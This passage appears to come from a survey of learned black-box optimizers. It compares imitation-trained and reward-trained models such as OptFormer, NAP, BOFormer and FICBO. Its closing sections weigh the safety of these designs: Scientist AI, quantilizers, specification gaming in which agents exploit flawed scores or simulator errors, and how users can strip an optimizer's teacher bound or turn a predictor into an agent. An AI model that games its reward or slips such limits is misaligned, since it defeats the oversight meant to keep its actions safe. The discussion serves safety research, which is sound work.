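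Abreu and colleagues also describe how the "nothing new" claim could fail. Some questions require two facts when no single expert knows both, and a model could answer them if combining facts is simpler for it than memorizing every answer separately. By contrast, the chess model only has to favour the better of the moves that people already play, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result offers no evidence of novel solutions.

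Such voting is harder to use with optimizers. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, so many players choose the same one. A proposal with several continuous settings has an enormous number of possible values, so two good optimizers will rarely propose exactly the same point.

### JEPA-PS and random runs

JEPA-PS, the learned optimizer in *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, had the weakest training data of all. Its training runs consisted of random settings of simple control policies and their scores. Each setting was drawn independently, so the runs contained no search rule to copy. The network instead learns to predict its own internal summary of the run after the next trial is added. To propose a point, it converts the predicted summary into settings through a fixed random matrix, rescales them using the mean and spread of the points tried so far, and adds noise.

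On CartPole, where the maximum score is 500, random search averaged 60.5 over five runs and JEPA-PS averaged 365.8. A perfect imitator of random search would have scored about 60. JEPA-PS learned from data produced by random search but wasn't trained to copy its proposals, so the higher score doesn't contradict the teacher bound.

On new versions of CartPole with different physics, JEPA-PS beat an untrained network in the same search loop by 104 to 110 points over 100 paired runs. But the trained network apparently hadn't learned which settings were good, because shuffling the scores among the settings during training made no difference to later performance. The search loop also accounts for much of the performance. With a rule that restarts the search when it stops improving, the untrained network scored at least 490 in 66% of runs, compared with 84% for the trained one.

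The paper's main finding, that JEPA-PS relies more on its history when the problem is smoother, is also uncertain because the abstract gives a correlation of 0.112 and the main text gives 0.738, both for seven environments.

Weak data can help a model, as OptFormer's predictions helped it rank random candidates, but it doesn't make the model a strong optimizer. The cross-entropy method, a classical algorithm that repeatedly fits a normal distribution to the best points so far, scored 500 in all five CartPole runs without any training data. It also scored 500 in every run on two of the new physics versions, where JEPA-PS averaged 437.5 and 319.9.

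## Optimizers trained on reward

A reward-trained optimizer learns from the results of its own searches on practice functions instead of from a teacher's logs. (Meindl and colleagues describe ZeroShotOpt's training as offline reinforcement learning, but that model never tries a proposal during training, so it belongs with the imitators.)

### Scoring the model's own runs

Most reward-trained optimizers maximize

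J(θ) = average over practice functions and runs of (r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …)

where rₜ is the reward for trial t and γ is a discount, usually 1 or slightly less. No teacher's proposal or score appears in J.

The simplest way to raise J is REINFORCE, which lowers the average over runs of

−Σₜ log π(xₜ | hₜ₋₁) · Rₜ

Here xₜ is the model's own proposal, and Rₜ measures how much better the rest of the run went than the other runs in the same batch. If xₜ came from a teacher and every Rₜ were 1, this would be the imitation loss. When the rest of a run goes worse than average, Rₜ is negative, and training makes the proposal less likely. The model also has to explore, because it can learn that a proposal is good only by trying it.

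The reward can take several forms. The table applies four of them to the toy tuning run.

| Reward | Trial 1 (0.695) | Trial 2 (0.716) | Trial 3 (0.660) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 0.695 | 0.716 | 0.660 |
| Improvement on the best so far | none yet | 0.021 | 0 |
| Best value so far | 0.695 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Difference from the group's average | 0.005 | 0.026 | −0.030 |

Summing the values amounts to minimizing cumulative regret, so the bad third trial counts against the model. Improvements sum to the final best value minus the starting one, so the third trial carries no penalty. Summing the best value so far also ignores the bad trial, but it counts an early discovery again at every later trial, which rewards finding good values early. The last row applies when the model makes several proposals at once and training compares them with each other.

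Reward training also averages over lucky and unlucky runs, while conditioning a model on a good run does not. In the earlier example of a safe Adam setting and a risky SGD setting, a model conditioned on zero regret always proposes SGD. A reward-trained model would try both settings on many functions, average 0.74 accuracy with Adam and 0.6075 with SGD, and learn to propose Adam.

### Gradient descent through known functions

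In *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent neural networks as optimizers. A recurrent network keeps an internal memory and updates it after every trial, instead of rereading the whole history before each proposal. Yutian Chen later led the work on OptFormer.

The training functions were random samples from a Gaussian process. The researchers could calculate the gradients of these functions, so they didn't need REINFORCE. Instead, they backpropagated the total loss over a run through every function value and proposal to the network's weights. The trained network needs only function values. Training started with runs of 10 trials and gradually lengthened them to 100.

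The networks were trained on one of three losses: the sum of the function values, the observed improvement, or the expected improvement (EI) according to the Gaussian process that generated the function. The EI loss uses a teacher's formula to reward the network for proposing points that EI scores highly, but doesn't require it to match EI's own proposals. On test functions, the networks trained on either form of improvement beat the one trained on the sum, which explored less and often missed the global optimum. Observed improvement worked about as well as EI on standard benchmarks and needs no Gaussian-process calculations.

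The researchers mainly compared the networks with Spearmint, a Bayesian optimization package. On new samples from the training distribution, they also ran a version of Spearmint that had the true settings of the Gaussian process. This version was among the best methods in most cases, but the networks began to outperform it from six dimensions upward. The networks also matched Spearmint and two other packages, TPE and SMAC, on several hyperparameter tuning tasks, including one for a residual network where a single trial took at least 16 GPU hours. On the two-dimensional Branin function, the networks computed 100 proposals in 0.1 seconds, while Spearmint took 1,239 seconds.

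These networks were trained on reward, without logged runs or a teacher to imitate. But each network handles only one number of dimensions, and training becomes difficult for long runs.

### Logged results as practice functions

In real tuning, the slopes are unknown and a single trial can take hours. To avoid these problems, Maraval and colleagues trained their transformer, the Neural Acquisition Process (NAP), using the logged results of each past task as a practice function. During training, NAP can propose only settings that somebody has already evaluated, and the program looks up the results. NAP does not copy the algorithms that collected the data.

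Lookup matters because reward training uses many queries. NAP trained for 2,000 rounds of 60 runs with 24 trials each, or 2.88 million queries. One test problem was tuning a solver for integer programs, where each trial takes two hours. Running 2.88 million of those trials live, one after another, would take more than 650 years.

NAP scores every candidate and is more likely to propose those with higher scores. The reward at each trial is the best value so far, which is a sparse signal because it changes only when a trial sets a new record. If an untrained model picks points at random, the chance that trial t sets a new record is 1/t, since each of the first t points is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records in T trials is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about 3.8 for 24 trials and only 5.2 for 100. Training doesn't solve the problem, because a model that finds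 the best point early sets even fewer records.

This is why Maraval and colleagues also train NAP to predict the values of some recorded points from others, taken in random order. On tuning tasks for XGBoost, the full NAP did better than a version trained on reward alone. It also did better than a version in which the same kind of network only predicted values and EI chose the next point, which suggests that learning to choose points helped beyond learning to predict values.

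NAP was compared with OptFormer on six search spaces from HPO-B, with OptFormer ranking its proposals by EI. The optimizers could choose only settings with recorded results, so the scores did not rely on a fitted approximation. Both models beat the other methods, and after 100 trials their regrets were statistically similar. NAP had about 15 million parameters, compared with OptFormer's 250 million, and used about 80,000 recorded evaluations per search space, compared with more than 3 million. It also needed 2% of OptFormer's computing time. However, NAP needs a new model for each search space, while a single OptFormer model handles them all.

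In another test, on chip design, NAP trained on data collected by a genetic algorithm. It beat the other methods in the comparison, but Maraval and colleagues didn't include the genetic algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether NAP outperformed the source of its data.

### Demonstrations without imitation

*BOFormer* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to optimize several objectives at once, such as a model's quality and size. An existing algorithm supplies a few example runs, but the transformer isn't trained to match them. Success means covering as much area as possible. Suppose each setting has two scores between 0 and 1. A setting that scores 0.8 and 0.5 covers a rectangle with an area of 0.40. Adding a setting that scores 0.5 and 0.9 extends the covered area to only 0.60, because the two rectangles overlap. With more objectives, the area becomes a volume, called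 the hypervolume.

The reward is the gain in hypervolume divided by the remaining gap to the best possible value. If the best possible hypervolume is 0.70, going from 0.40 to 0.60 gives a reward of 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. Going from 0.68 to 0.69 still gives 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, so small improvements near the end remain worth finding. Calculating this reward requires knowing the best possible hypervolume, which is available for practice functions but not for real tasks.

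BOFormer starts from scratch and trains on samples from Gaussian processes. It uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward after each possible proposal. Each of the 3,000 training episodes has a 1% chance of using proposals from qNEHVI, a rule based on expected gain in hypervolume, instead of BOFormer's own, so about 30 episodes use qNEHVI. Q-learning can learn from another method's proposals because it estimates how good they were rather than imitating them.

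BOFormer covered less hypervolume without these few demonstrations. Replacing qNEHVI with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that was generally weaker on those tasks, removed almost all of their benefit. A good teacher can therefore help even when the objective doesn't reward imitating it.

The table shows the average hypervolume over seven synthetic problems and over five tasks that tune a 3D-graphics method, calculated from Hung and colleagues' reported results. They extended FSAF, an earlier reward-trained method from *Reinforced Few-Shot Acquisition Function Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2021), to several objectives.

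| Method | Source of its behaviour | Synthetic problems | 3D-graphics tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOFormer | Reward | 0.689 | 0.929 |
| FSAF | Reward | 0.616 | 0.929 |
| qNEHVI | Hand-written rule | 0.671 | 0.911 |
| OptFormer | Imitation | 0.612 | 0.827 |

BOFormer had a higher hypervolume than qNEHVI on 9 of the 12 problems, though several of the differences are tiny. Reward training alone doesn't explain the advantage, because FSAF did much worse than qNEHVI on the synthetic problems.

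Hung and colleagues' version of OptFormer, trained on runs of rules like qNEHVI, scored below qNEHVI on all 12 problems, as the teacher bound predicts. But they trained it for only 1,000 episodes with a batch size of one, and they think it suffered because the test problems had different numbers of inputs from the training problems. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about imitation at the scale of the original OptFormer.

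### Learning during the tuning job

*GRPOformer* (Guo, Pan and Zhai, 2025) trains a transformer with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method borrowed from work on language models, and doesn't use logged runs or demonstrations. In each round, the transformer proposes a group of settings, measures them all, and adds the results to its history. Training then raises the probability of the settings that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Guo and colleagues describe the model as building its history and learning its strategy at the same time.

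They tested it on 36 tasks, each pairing one of six learning algorithms with one of six datasets. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random-search baseline and 1 matches the best accuracy found by any of the compared methods.

| Method | Tasks on which it beat random search | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPOformer | 34 of 36 | 0.919 |
| SBOA | 33 of 36 | 0.868 |
| BOFormer | 32 of 36 | 0.577 |
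| OptFormer | 28 of 36 | 0.436 |
| GRPOformer without the GRPO updates | 30 of 36 | 0.526 |

The last row shows that the reward signal matters a lot within this system. The large lead over OptFormer is harder to interpret, because SBOA, a search heuristic that doesn't learn from other tasks, beat OptFormer by almost as much. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they trained OptFormer or how they adapted BOFormer from several objectives to one. They also don't say whether a group of proposals counts as one trial or several, which could make a big difference when each trial uses a lot of resources.

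### Learning when to trust a second opinion

Reward training can also teach a model to use information that standard optimizers ignore. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) describes FICBO, a model trained to optimize using easily obtained but possibly unreliable feedback on every candidate. The feedback might come from an expert or a rough simulation, and the model must infer its reliability from its own trials.

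FICBO learns from scratch with REINFORCE, and its reward is the improvement over the best value so far. It trains on randomly generated tasks in which the second opinion ranges from accurate to misleading. In some tasks, for example, the opinion is based on only some of the inputs that matter. FICBO also learns to predict values, as NAP does.

One real test was to find the wing shape with the highest ratio of lift to drag, given a second opinion based only on lift. That opinion is good until drag starts to rise sharply. The table shows regret summed over 30 trials and averaged over 100 runs, where lower is better.

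| Method | Regret with lift-only advice |
|---|---|
| FICBO, two versions | 3.6 and 4.3 |
| Bayesian optimization that weights candidates by the advice | 7.8 and 8.2 |
| Random search | 12.7 |
| Always following the advice | 24.2 |

FICBO followed the advice at first but stopped within a few trials. Blumer and colleagues' main comparisons don't include OptFormer, and FICBO has no teacher. The closest equivalent to a teacher is a network of the same kind that doesn't receive the advice, and FICBO beat it on the synthetic functions.

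### Fine-tuning an imitator with a penalty

A model can also be trained by imitation first and then on reward. Klein and colleagues suggest this for the BBO-Pile models, to help them choose the best strategy for each search space or learn new strategies. Reward training may erase useful behaviour that the model learned by imitation. A common remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy.

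Let π₀ be the imitated policy and r(x) the reward for proposal x. The new policy π maximizes

Σₓ π(x) · r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the imitated one, and β sets the price of leaving the imitated policy. The best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all proposals. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

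For example, suppose the imitated policy gives three proposals probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.600, 0.815 and 2.009, which add up to 3.424. Dividing each product by this sum gives the third row of the table.

| β | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
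|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

The right β depends on the scale of the rewards. If a typical improvement in accuracy is 0.02, β = 1 changes the odds between two proposals by only about 2%, while β = 0.005 changes them by a factor of about 55.

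Exact fine-tuning of this kind can raise the average score, but like ranking, it can't create a proposal that the imitated policy never makes. It multiplies the policy's probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero. If the rewards differ by at most R, no proposal's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(R/β), so β has much the same role as the number of candidates in ranking. Over a whole run, r(x) has to include the future rewards that x makes possible, minus future penalties, because an informative trial may have no immediate reward.

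Two of the systems above use related penalties. FSAF is trained with a Kullback–Leibler penalty that pulls the distribution of the network's weights toward a prior built using EI or probability of improvement. The penalty does not apply directly to the network's proposals. GRPOformer's penalty compares each new policy with the policy just before the update. It prevents sudden changes, and removing it lowered the average score from 0.919 to 0.798. But that comparison point changes with every update, so the policy can drift any distance from where it started.

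No published study seems to have trained a transformer to imitate tuning algorithms from their logs, fine-tuned it on reward, and then compared it with each of its teachers on the same tasks. Yao and colleagues came close by training their imitation model further on results, but they compared it with the imitation-only version and not with the teachers. Lange and colleagues also improved an imitation model on results, but it imitated an evolution strategy, and the gains didn't carry over to other tasks.

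*Symbol* (2024) is probably the closest match that includes a teacher. Its network writes update rules for a population of candidate solutions. One version, rewarded for imitating an existing optimizer's search behaviour, sometimes beat that optimizer. Another version, also rewarded for exploration, beat it consistently. Because that version was trained on both rewards together, the experiment doesn't show how much reward training would improve a network that had already learned to imitate its teacher.

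### Correcting a teacher's flaws

Reward training is most useful when the teacher has a known weakness. Expected improvement (EI), for example, chooses each trial as if it were the last. Suppose two trials remain. One proposal is certain to raise accuracy by 0.8 points. One of ten others would raise it by 5 points, but nobody knows which. Another proposal can't raise accuracy, but its result would show which of the ten is the good one. EI chooses the certain 0.8 points, because each of the ten has an expected gain of only 0.5. Running the informative proposal first would allow a gain of 5 points on the second trial. A model trained to imitate EI would copy its choice, but reward training can teach it to make the better one.

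EI gives these options values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so it takes the certain gain of 0.8 points. If it then guesses among the ten, its total gain averages 0.8 + 0.1 × 4.2 = 1.22 points. A model trained on the total improvement over two trials would learn to make the informative proposal first and gain 5 points. A perfect copy of EI would repeat EI's mistake, because every label in the logs contains it.

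The recurrent networks provide some evidence that this happens in practice. Spearmint fell behind them in six or more dimensions even when it was given the true Gaussian-process settings, so wrong assumptions about the functions can't explain the gap. Chen, Hoffman and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to exploit more because they had a fixed number of trials. Spearmint's search for the point with the highest EI may also have become less accurate in more dimensions.

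BOFormer and NAP receive the current trial number, either as a fraction of the budget or together with the budget, so they can change their behaviour as the run nears its end. Planning ahead may explain BOFormer's lead over qNEHVI, but Hung and colleagues didn't test how much of the lead came from it.

### Dependence on the practice functions

A reward-trained model learns whatever works on its training functions, including strategies that fail elsewhere. Blumer and colleagues showed this by changing how they generated the advice in training. In one version, they derived the advice from the true objective and then added the usual distortions. The resulting model did almost as well as the standard one when the advice on wing shapes was accurate. But its training had given it too little reason to distrust the advice, and with lift-only advice its regret was 24.6, about the same as always following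 the advice and nearly twice that of random search.

BOFormer had a milder form of the problem. Its hypervolume on a pair of smooth functions, Branin and Currin, was 0.448, against 0.477 for qNEHVI. Hung and colleagues attribute the lower score to these functions varying more slowly than most of the others. Models trained by imitation also get worse on unfamiliar functions, as BBO-Pile's did, but their training at least includes a strategy that people designed to work broadly.

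A model trained on fitted approximations of real tasks could also learn their errors. Suppose the best real accuracy on a family of tasks is 0.75, but the fitted functions wrongly give 0.78 in one corner of the search space where the true accuracy is 0.70. An ordinary optimizer tuning the fitted function would also end up in that corner, but on a real task it would measure 0.70 there and move on. A reward-trained model could learn to go straight to the corner because doing so earned the highest reward in training, and it would then waste its first real trials there.

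None of the studies above measured how often this happens. Maraval and colleagues reduced the risk by using recorded results. When they had too few, they generated extra practice functions from a Gaussian process. They kept the new inputs within 0.05 of recorded ones because the generated values are realistic only near real data.

### No named algorithm to compare with

Researchers can check a model trained to imitate an optimizer by running both on the same history and comparing their proposals. With a model trained on reward, there is no teacher to compare against. They can measure its scores, but a low score may result from either an error by the model or a hard function, and a good score doesn't identify the rule the model follows.

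Blumer and colleagues counted how many of FICBO's top five candidates were also in the second opinion's top five. The overlap stayed almost complete when the second opinion was reliable, but collapsed within a few trials when the second opinion measured only lift. This shows how much FICBO relied on the second opinion, but not how it chose among the remaining candidates.

Another approach trains on results but keeps the learned strategy readable. In *Code-to-Harness* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent repeatedly wrote optimizer programs and tested each against the current best program on new practice functions. A new program replaced it only if it had lower regret. The agent then summarized the winning program and its practice record in 197 words, and the researchers froze this text before the final tests.

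The practice functions were stretched bowls in eight dimensions, and the winning program minimized along one coordinate at a time. With 20 trials, its average regret was 17.1, compared with 28.7 for a strengthened version of Bayesian optimization. The regret of Google's Gemini Flash language model was 64.2 without the text and 32.9 with it, so the text gave the model only part of the program's advantage. In a larger test with 30 new functions, the text again cut the model's regret by about half, from 69.5 to 36.0.

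A reader can inspect the program, run it on any history and compare its proposals with those of a model that follows the text. But the same reward can lead to different algorithms. When Wu and colleagues repeated the whole process, the agent found a different program and wrote a text that shared no sentences with the first. A third attempt produced a program that failed their validation test.

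## Whether the teacher bound makes an optimizer safer

The safety argument for imitation is that it steers a model toward strategies people already know, while reward training can produce any strategy that scores well on the practice functions. An imitator's proposals should resemble those of a known algorithm, so users can roughly predict what it will try, and testers can run that algorithm on the same history and compare the two. Imitation training also doesn't optimize the score of the model's own proposals, so it doesn't teach the model to exploit errors in the score.

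Experiments with OptFormer and the BBO-Pile models support the claim that these optimizers resemble their teachers, at least on tasks close to the training data. The claim about training follows from the loss function. The inference from these claims to safety rests on argument, since none of the studies of these optimizers measured harm.

Ordinary tuning can do little harm. In the toy job, the model chooses among 2,000 combinations (1,000 learning-rate levels for each of SGD and Adam), all within a range the user set, and the worst choice wastes a training run. Safety matters more when the model proposes laboratory experiments or code.

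### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, that predicts without pursuing goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

They argue that an AI needs three properties to be dangerous as an agent: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. By their definition, a language model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed, and the imitation loss is the same kind of objective. They add that a program can still use such a model in a goal-directed way, by putting a goal in its input and acting on its output. This is how people use OptFormer,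 whose input includes the instruction to maximize accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues don't regard imitation as a safe route to powerful AI, because a model that imitates people may pick up their goals, including self-preservation. They also doubt that imitation would keep a model at human level, because the model learns from almost everyone's writing, can use fast search tools and can run as many cooperating copies. The worry about human goals doesn't apply to a network trained from scratch on runs of TPE or random search, which have no such goals to copy. It could apply to SemanticOpt, which started as a general language model.

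The point about copies does carry over to optimizers. The teacher bound compares a model and its teacher over the same number of trials. A thousand copies of the model searching in parallel will usually find something better than one run of the teacher, even if each copy is only as good as the teacher.

Scientist AI would choose experiments by information gain, the amount by which a result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose a chemist thinks a low yield is equally likely to be caused by heat destroying the product or by an impure ingredient. If cooling the mixture has a 90% chance of helping under the heat theory and a 10% chance under the impurity theory, trying it has an information gain of about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. Repeating the best recipe so far has no information gain if both theories predict the same result, although a small variation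 on that recipe might score highest on expected improvement.

A separate network would propose experiments, giving higher probability to those with more information gain. To train it, the system would repeatedly sample a candidate experiment, a theory, and a result that the theory predicts, and use these simulated results to estimate the gain. A second copy of Scientist AI would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments before humans ran the chosen ones. Bengio and colleagues also want to rule out experiments that gain information by tampering with its source.

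This plan is closer to OptFormer's ranked version than to its imitated policy. In the ranked version, OptFormer's predictions of results correspond to Scientist AI's forecasts, and a short, readable formula makes the choice. In the imitated policy, the network makes the choice internally. So the change that lets OptFormer beat its teacher also lets people inspect the rule behind the choice.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the proposal into a formal argument. They require that training never reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions. Imitation from fixed logs meets the main part of this requirement. Klein and colleagues also chose their final models by validation loss on logged runs. Choosing the model that found the best settings in live use would have made selection depend on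 the effects of the models' predictions.

Under their theorem, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be modest, because nothing in training points toward those errors. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly, so the theorem doesn't give a measured level of risk. It also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

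### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a compromise between imitating and maximizing. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, ranks the actions by a score, and samples from the best fraction q of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top 10%.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and rescales the rest by 1/q, so its own probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

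Σₐ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ D(a) · c(a)

The average harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution, however badly the score is chosen. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives examples of 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If one in 10,000 of the trusted proposals would release a toxic gas, the 1% quantilizer makes such a proposal at most 1% of the time.

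Choosing the best of 100 imitated proposals has the same ceiling but selects a little less strongly.

| | 1% quantilizer | Best of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factor on any probability | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of picking from the top-scoring 1% | 100% | 63% |
| Chance of picking from the top-scoring 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Average percentile of the choice | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Divergence from the trusted distribution (nats) | 4.61 | 3.62 |

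A program can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing 1,000 proposals and picking one of the top ten at random. Any given kind of proposal is still at most 100 times as likely to be picked as it is to appear in a single draw. If that kind has probability p in each draw, the 1,000 draws contain 1,000p such proposals on average, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked.

How small q should be depends on what the score leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats true performance as the score plus an unmeasured part, and assumes that the unmeasured part lowers the trusted distribution's performance by at most k on average. If that part can only do harm, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. For example, if the average score is 60 for imitation (q = 1), 64 for the top 10% and 68 for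 the top 1%, the lower bounds on true performance are 60 − k, 64 − 10k and 68 − 100k.

| Strategy | Guarantee with k = 0.1 | Guarantee with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| q = 0.1 | 63 | 59 |
| q = 0.01 | 58 | 18 |

Taylor proved that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization under this assumption. Carey showed that the result changes if the unmeasured part can also be arbitrarily good. The trusted distribution may then include rare disasters offset by rare triumphs, and a quantilizer could keep the disasters while discarding the triumphs. In that case, only exact imitation still has a guarantee.

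Carey also tested quantilizers, here networks trained to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations, on three control tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned, and an agent trained on that score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers achieved better true performance than the reward-trained agents on all three tasks. The 1% quantilizer, which learned from about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations, also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a car stuck between two hills and a pinball game. The theory gave them a guarantee only for pinball.

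### Many trials

The guarantee applies to a single choice, but an optimizer makes many. If one bad proposal is enough to cause harm, the total risk grows only in proportion to the number of trials. But if harm requires three particular proposals in a row, each with a one-in-1,000 chance under the imitated policy, the chance of all three is one in a billion. Ranking 100 candidates at each step can raise the chance of each proposal to 9.5% and the chance of all three to about 0.09%, almost a million times higher.

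A search could also drift toward a dangerous region in small steps. Vizier's trust region keeps each trial near an earlier one, so each step may look ordinary given the history even if ranking pushes every step in the same direction.

Keeping the total factor at 100 over 100 trials would limit each trial to a factor of about 1.047. The quantilizer could then discard only the lowest-scoring 4.5% of proposals at each step, which would hardly improve on imitation. Quantilizing whole runs instead would require a score for each complete run before the first trial. OptFormer can simulate runs, but Dery and colleagues found that simulating even 10 trials ahead hurt performance.

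MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied a quantilizing agent that moves between states, some of which give false rewards. Their guarantee is strong if the agent can keep earning reward in one place, but can be much weaker if it has to travel between good states.

Scientist AI has the same difficulty. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. Bengio and colleagues (2026) point out that many acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect, so someone has to check or assume that the whole sequence is safe. For example, if 100 releases each raise the log-odds by 0.05 and the effects add, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, which takes a one-in-10,000 risk to about 1.5%.

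### Low scores can still mean harm

The teacher bound limits an optimizer's score, which may have little to do with the harm the optimizer causes. Random search is one of the weakest teachers, but it may propose dangerous mixtures more often than a careful optimizer because it tries the whole allowed range and ignores the results. A perfect copy of random search satisfies every version of the bound and is just as dangerous.

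A model that imitates its teacher closely enough is about as safe as the teacher. If no set of runs differs in probability by more than 0.01 between the two, the chance of a harmful run can't differ by more than 0.01 either, even if nobody defined the harm in advance. But the losses that Klein and colleagues measured are far too high to guarantee such closeness, and matching score curves don't show whether the model also matches its teacher on harms that the score doesn't measure.

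The reply also needs a teacher with a good safety record. After 300 independent proposals without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 1% per proposal. If ranking can multiply that rate by 100, the bound for the ranked system is about 100%, which guarantees nothing. Showing with the same confidence that the ranked system's risk is below 1% per proposal would take about 30,000 accident-free proposals from the teacher.

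### Copying a maximizer

Most of the strong teachers choose the proposal that maximizes an acquisition function, so a faithful copy will also behave like a maximizer. Carey describes simulated swimmers that got free energy by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics. If a search space contains such an error, a Gaussian-process optimizer that finds unusually high scores there will propose more points nearby, and so will a faithful copy.

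A transformer that imitates an optimizer may be safer than a reward-trained one because it searches only about as hard as its teacher, using a rule that people can read, while a reward-trained model can learn during training to seek out errors in the score. That difference is plausible, but nobody has measured it for black-box optimizers. Carey's results don't settle it, because the demonstrations came from people playing the games. Imitating an algorithm that maximized the flawed score would have reproduced the exploit.

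### Unfamiliar tasks

On tasks far from its training data, a model may not resemble any teacher. The BBO-Pile models followed their teachers less closely on unfamiliar functions. *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* reports a sharper failure in an optimizer that was pretrained on control tasks and then compared with the cross-entropy method on five eight-dimensional BBOB functions. The optimizer was competitive only on the sphere function and clearly worse on three others. The result on the fifth was unreliable because the function's range didn't match the scale seen in training. Pretraining on BBOB runs closed most of the gap. This optimizer has no teacher, so the test shows a loss of skill, not a departure from a known algorithm.

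A user could compare the model with its teacher during the run and switch to the teacher when they disagree. But if running the teacher at every step is practical, there is less reason to use the model. Checking a random sample of proposals takes less computation. If the model departs from its teacher on 2% of proposals, 100 random checks have an 87% chance of including at least one departure, though a departure is hard to recognize when the teacher itself makes random choices.

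### Changing the model's use

Anyone who has the model can remove the bound without retraining it. Ranking its proposals was enough for OptFormer to beat Vizier, and setting RIBBO's target regret to zero let it beat its best teacher on several problems. This objection is better supported than the others because both results were measured. Always taking the most likely proposal also makes that proposal much more frequent. If the most likely value of each of three settings has a 10% chance, ordinary sampling picks the combination 0.1% of the time, so always taking it makes it 1,000 times as frequent.

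A company could keep the network private and offer only sampled proposals through an online service. Klein and colleagues published their models, so that protection isn't available for BBO-Pile. A user who wants better scores could choose a quantilizer with a modest q, which at least limits each step, but no one has to.

Scientist AI has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. They propose guardrails, but say technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

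### Experiments and code

Bengio and colleagues mention hyperparameter tuning as a case where even reinforcement learning would stay confined to the computer. They also think narrow agents with few available actions might be safe enough to use. An ordinary tuner fits that description, whether it learned by imitation or from reward, because the user's search space limits its actions.

A laboratory can set similar limits by fixing the ingredients and their maximum amounts. But ten ingredients with 1,000 levels each allow 10³⁰ recipes, too many to check, and some combinations may be dangerous even when each amount is harmless on its own. Code has no comparable list of settings. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) describes optimizers in which a language model organizes the decisions before each expensive evaluation, whereas traditional Bayesian optimization follows a fixed procedure.

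Screening each proposal becomes more important in these settings. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. Scientist AI would predict the patch's consequences, and the surrounding system would compare them with safety thresholds before allowing it.

Imitation may help least in open-ended experiments and code, where it is needed most. The available teachers there are mostly people and language models, so the imitator could again pick up human goals, and a tester would have no fixed algorithm to compare it with. Tuning, by contrast, has teachers such as TPE and Vizier, whose rules people can read and run on any history.
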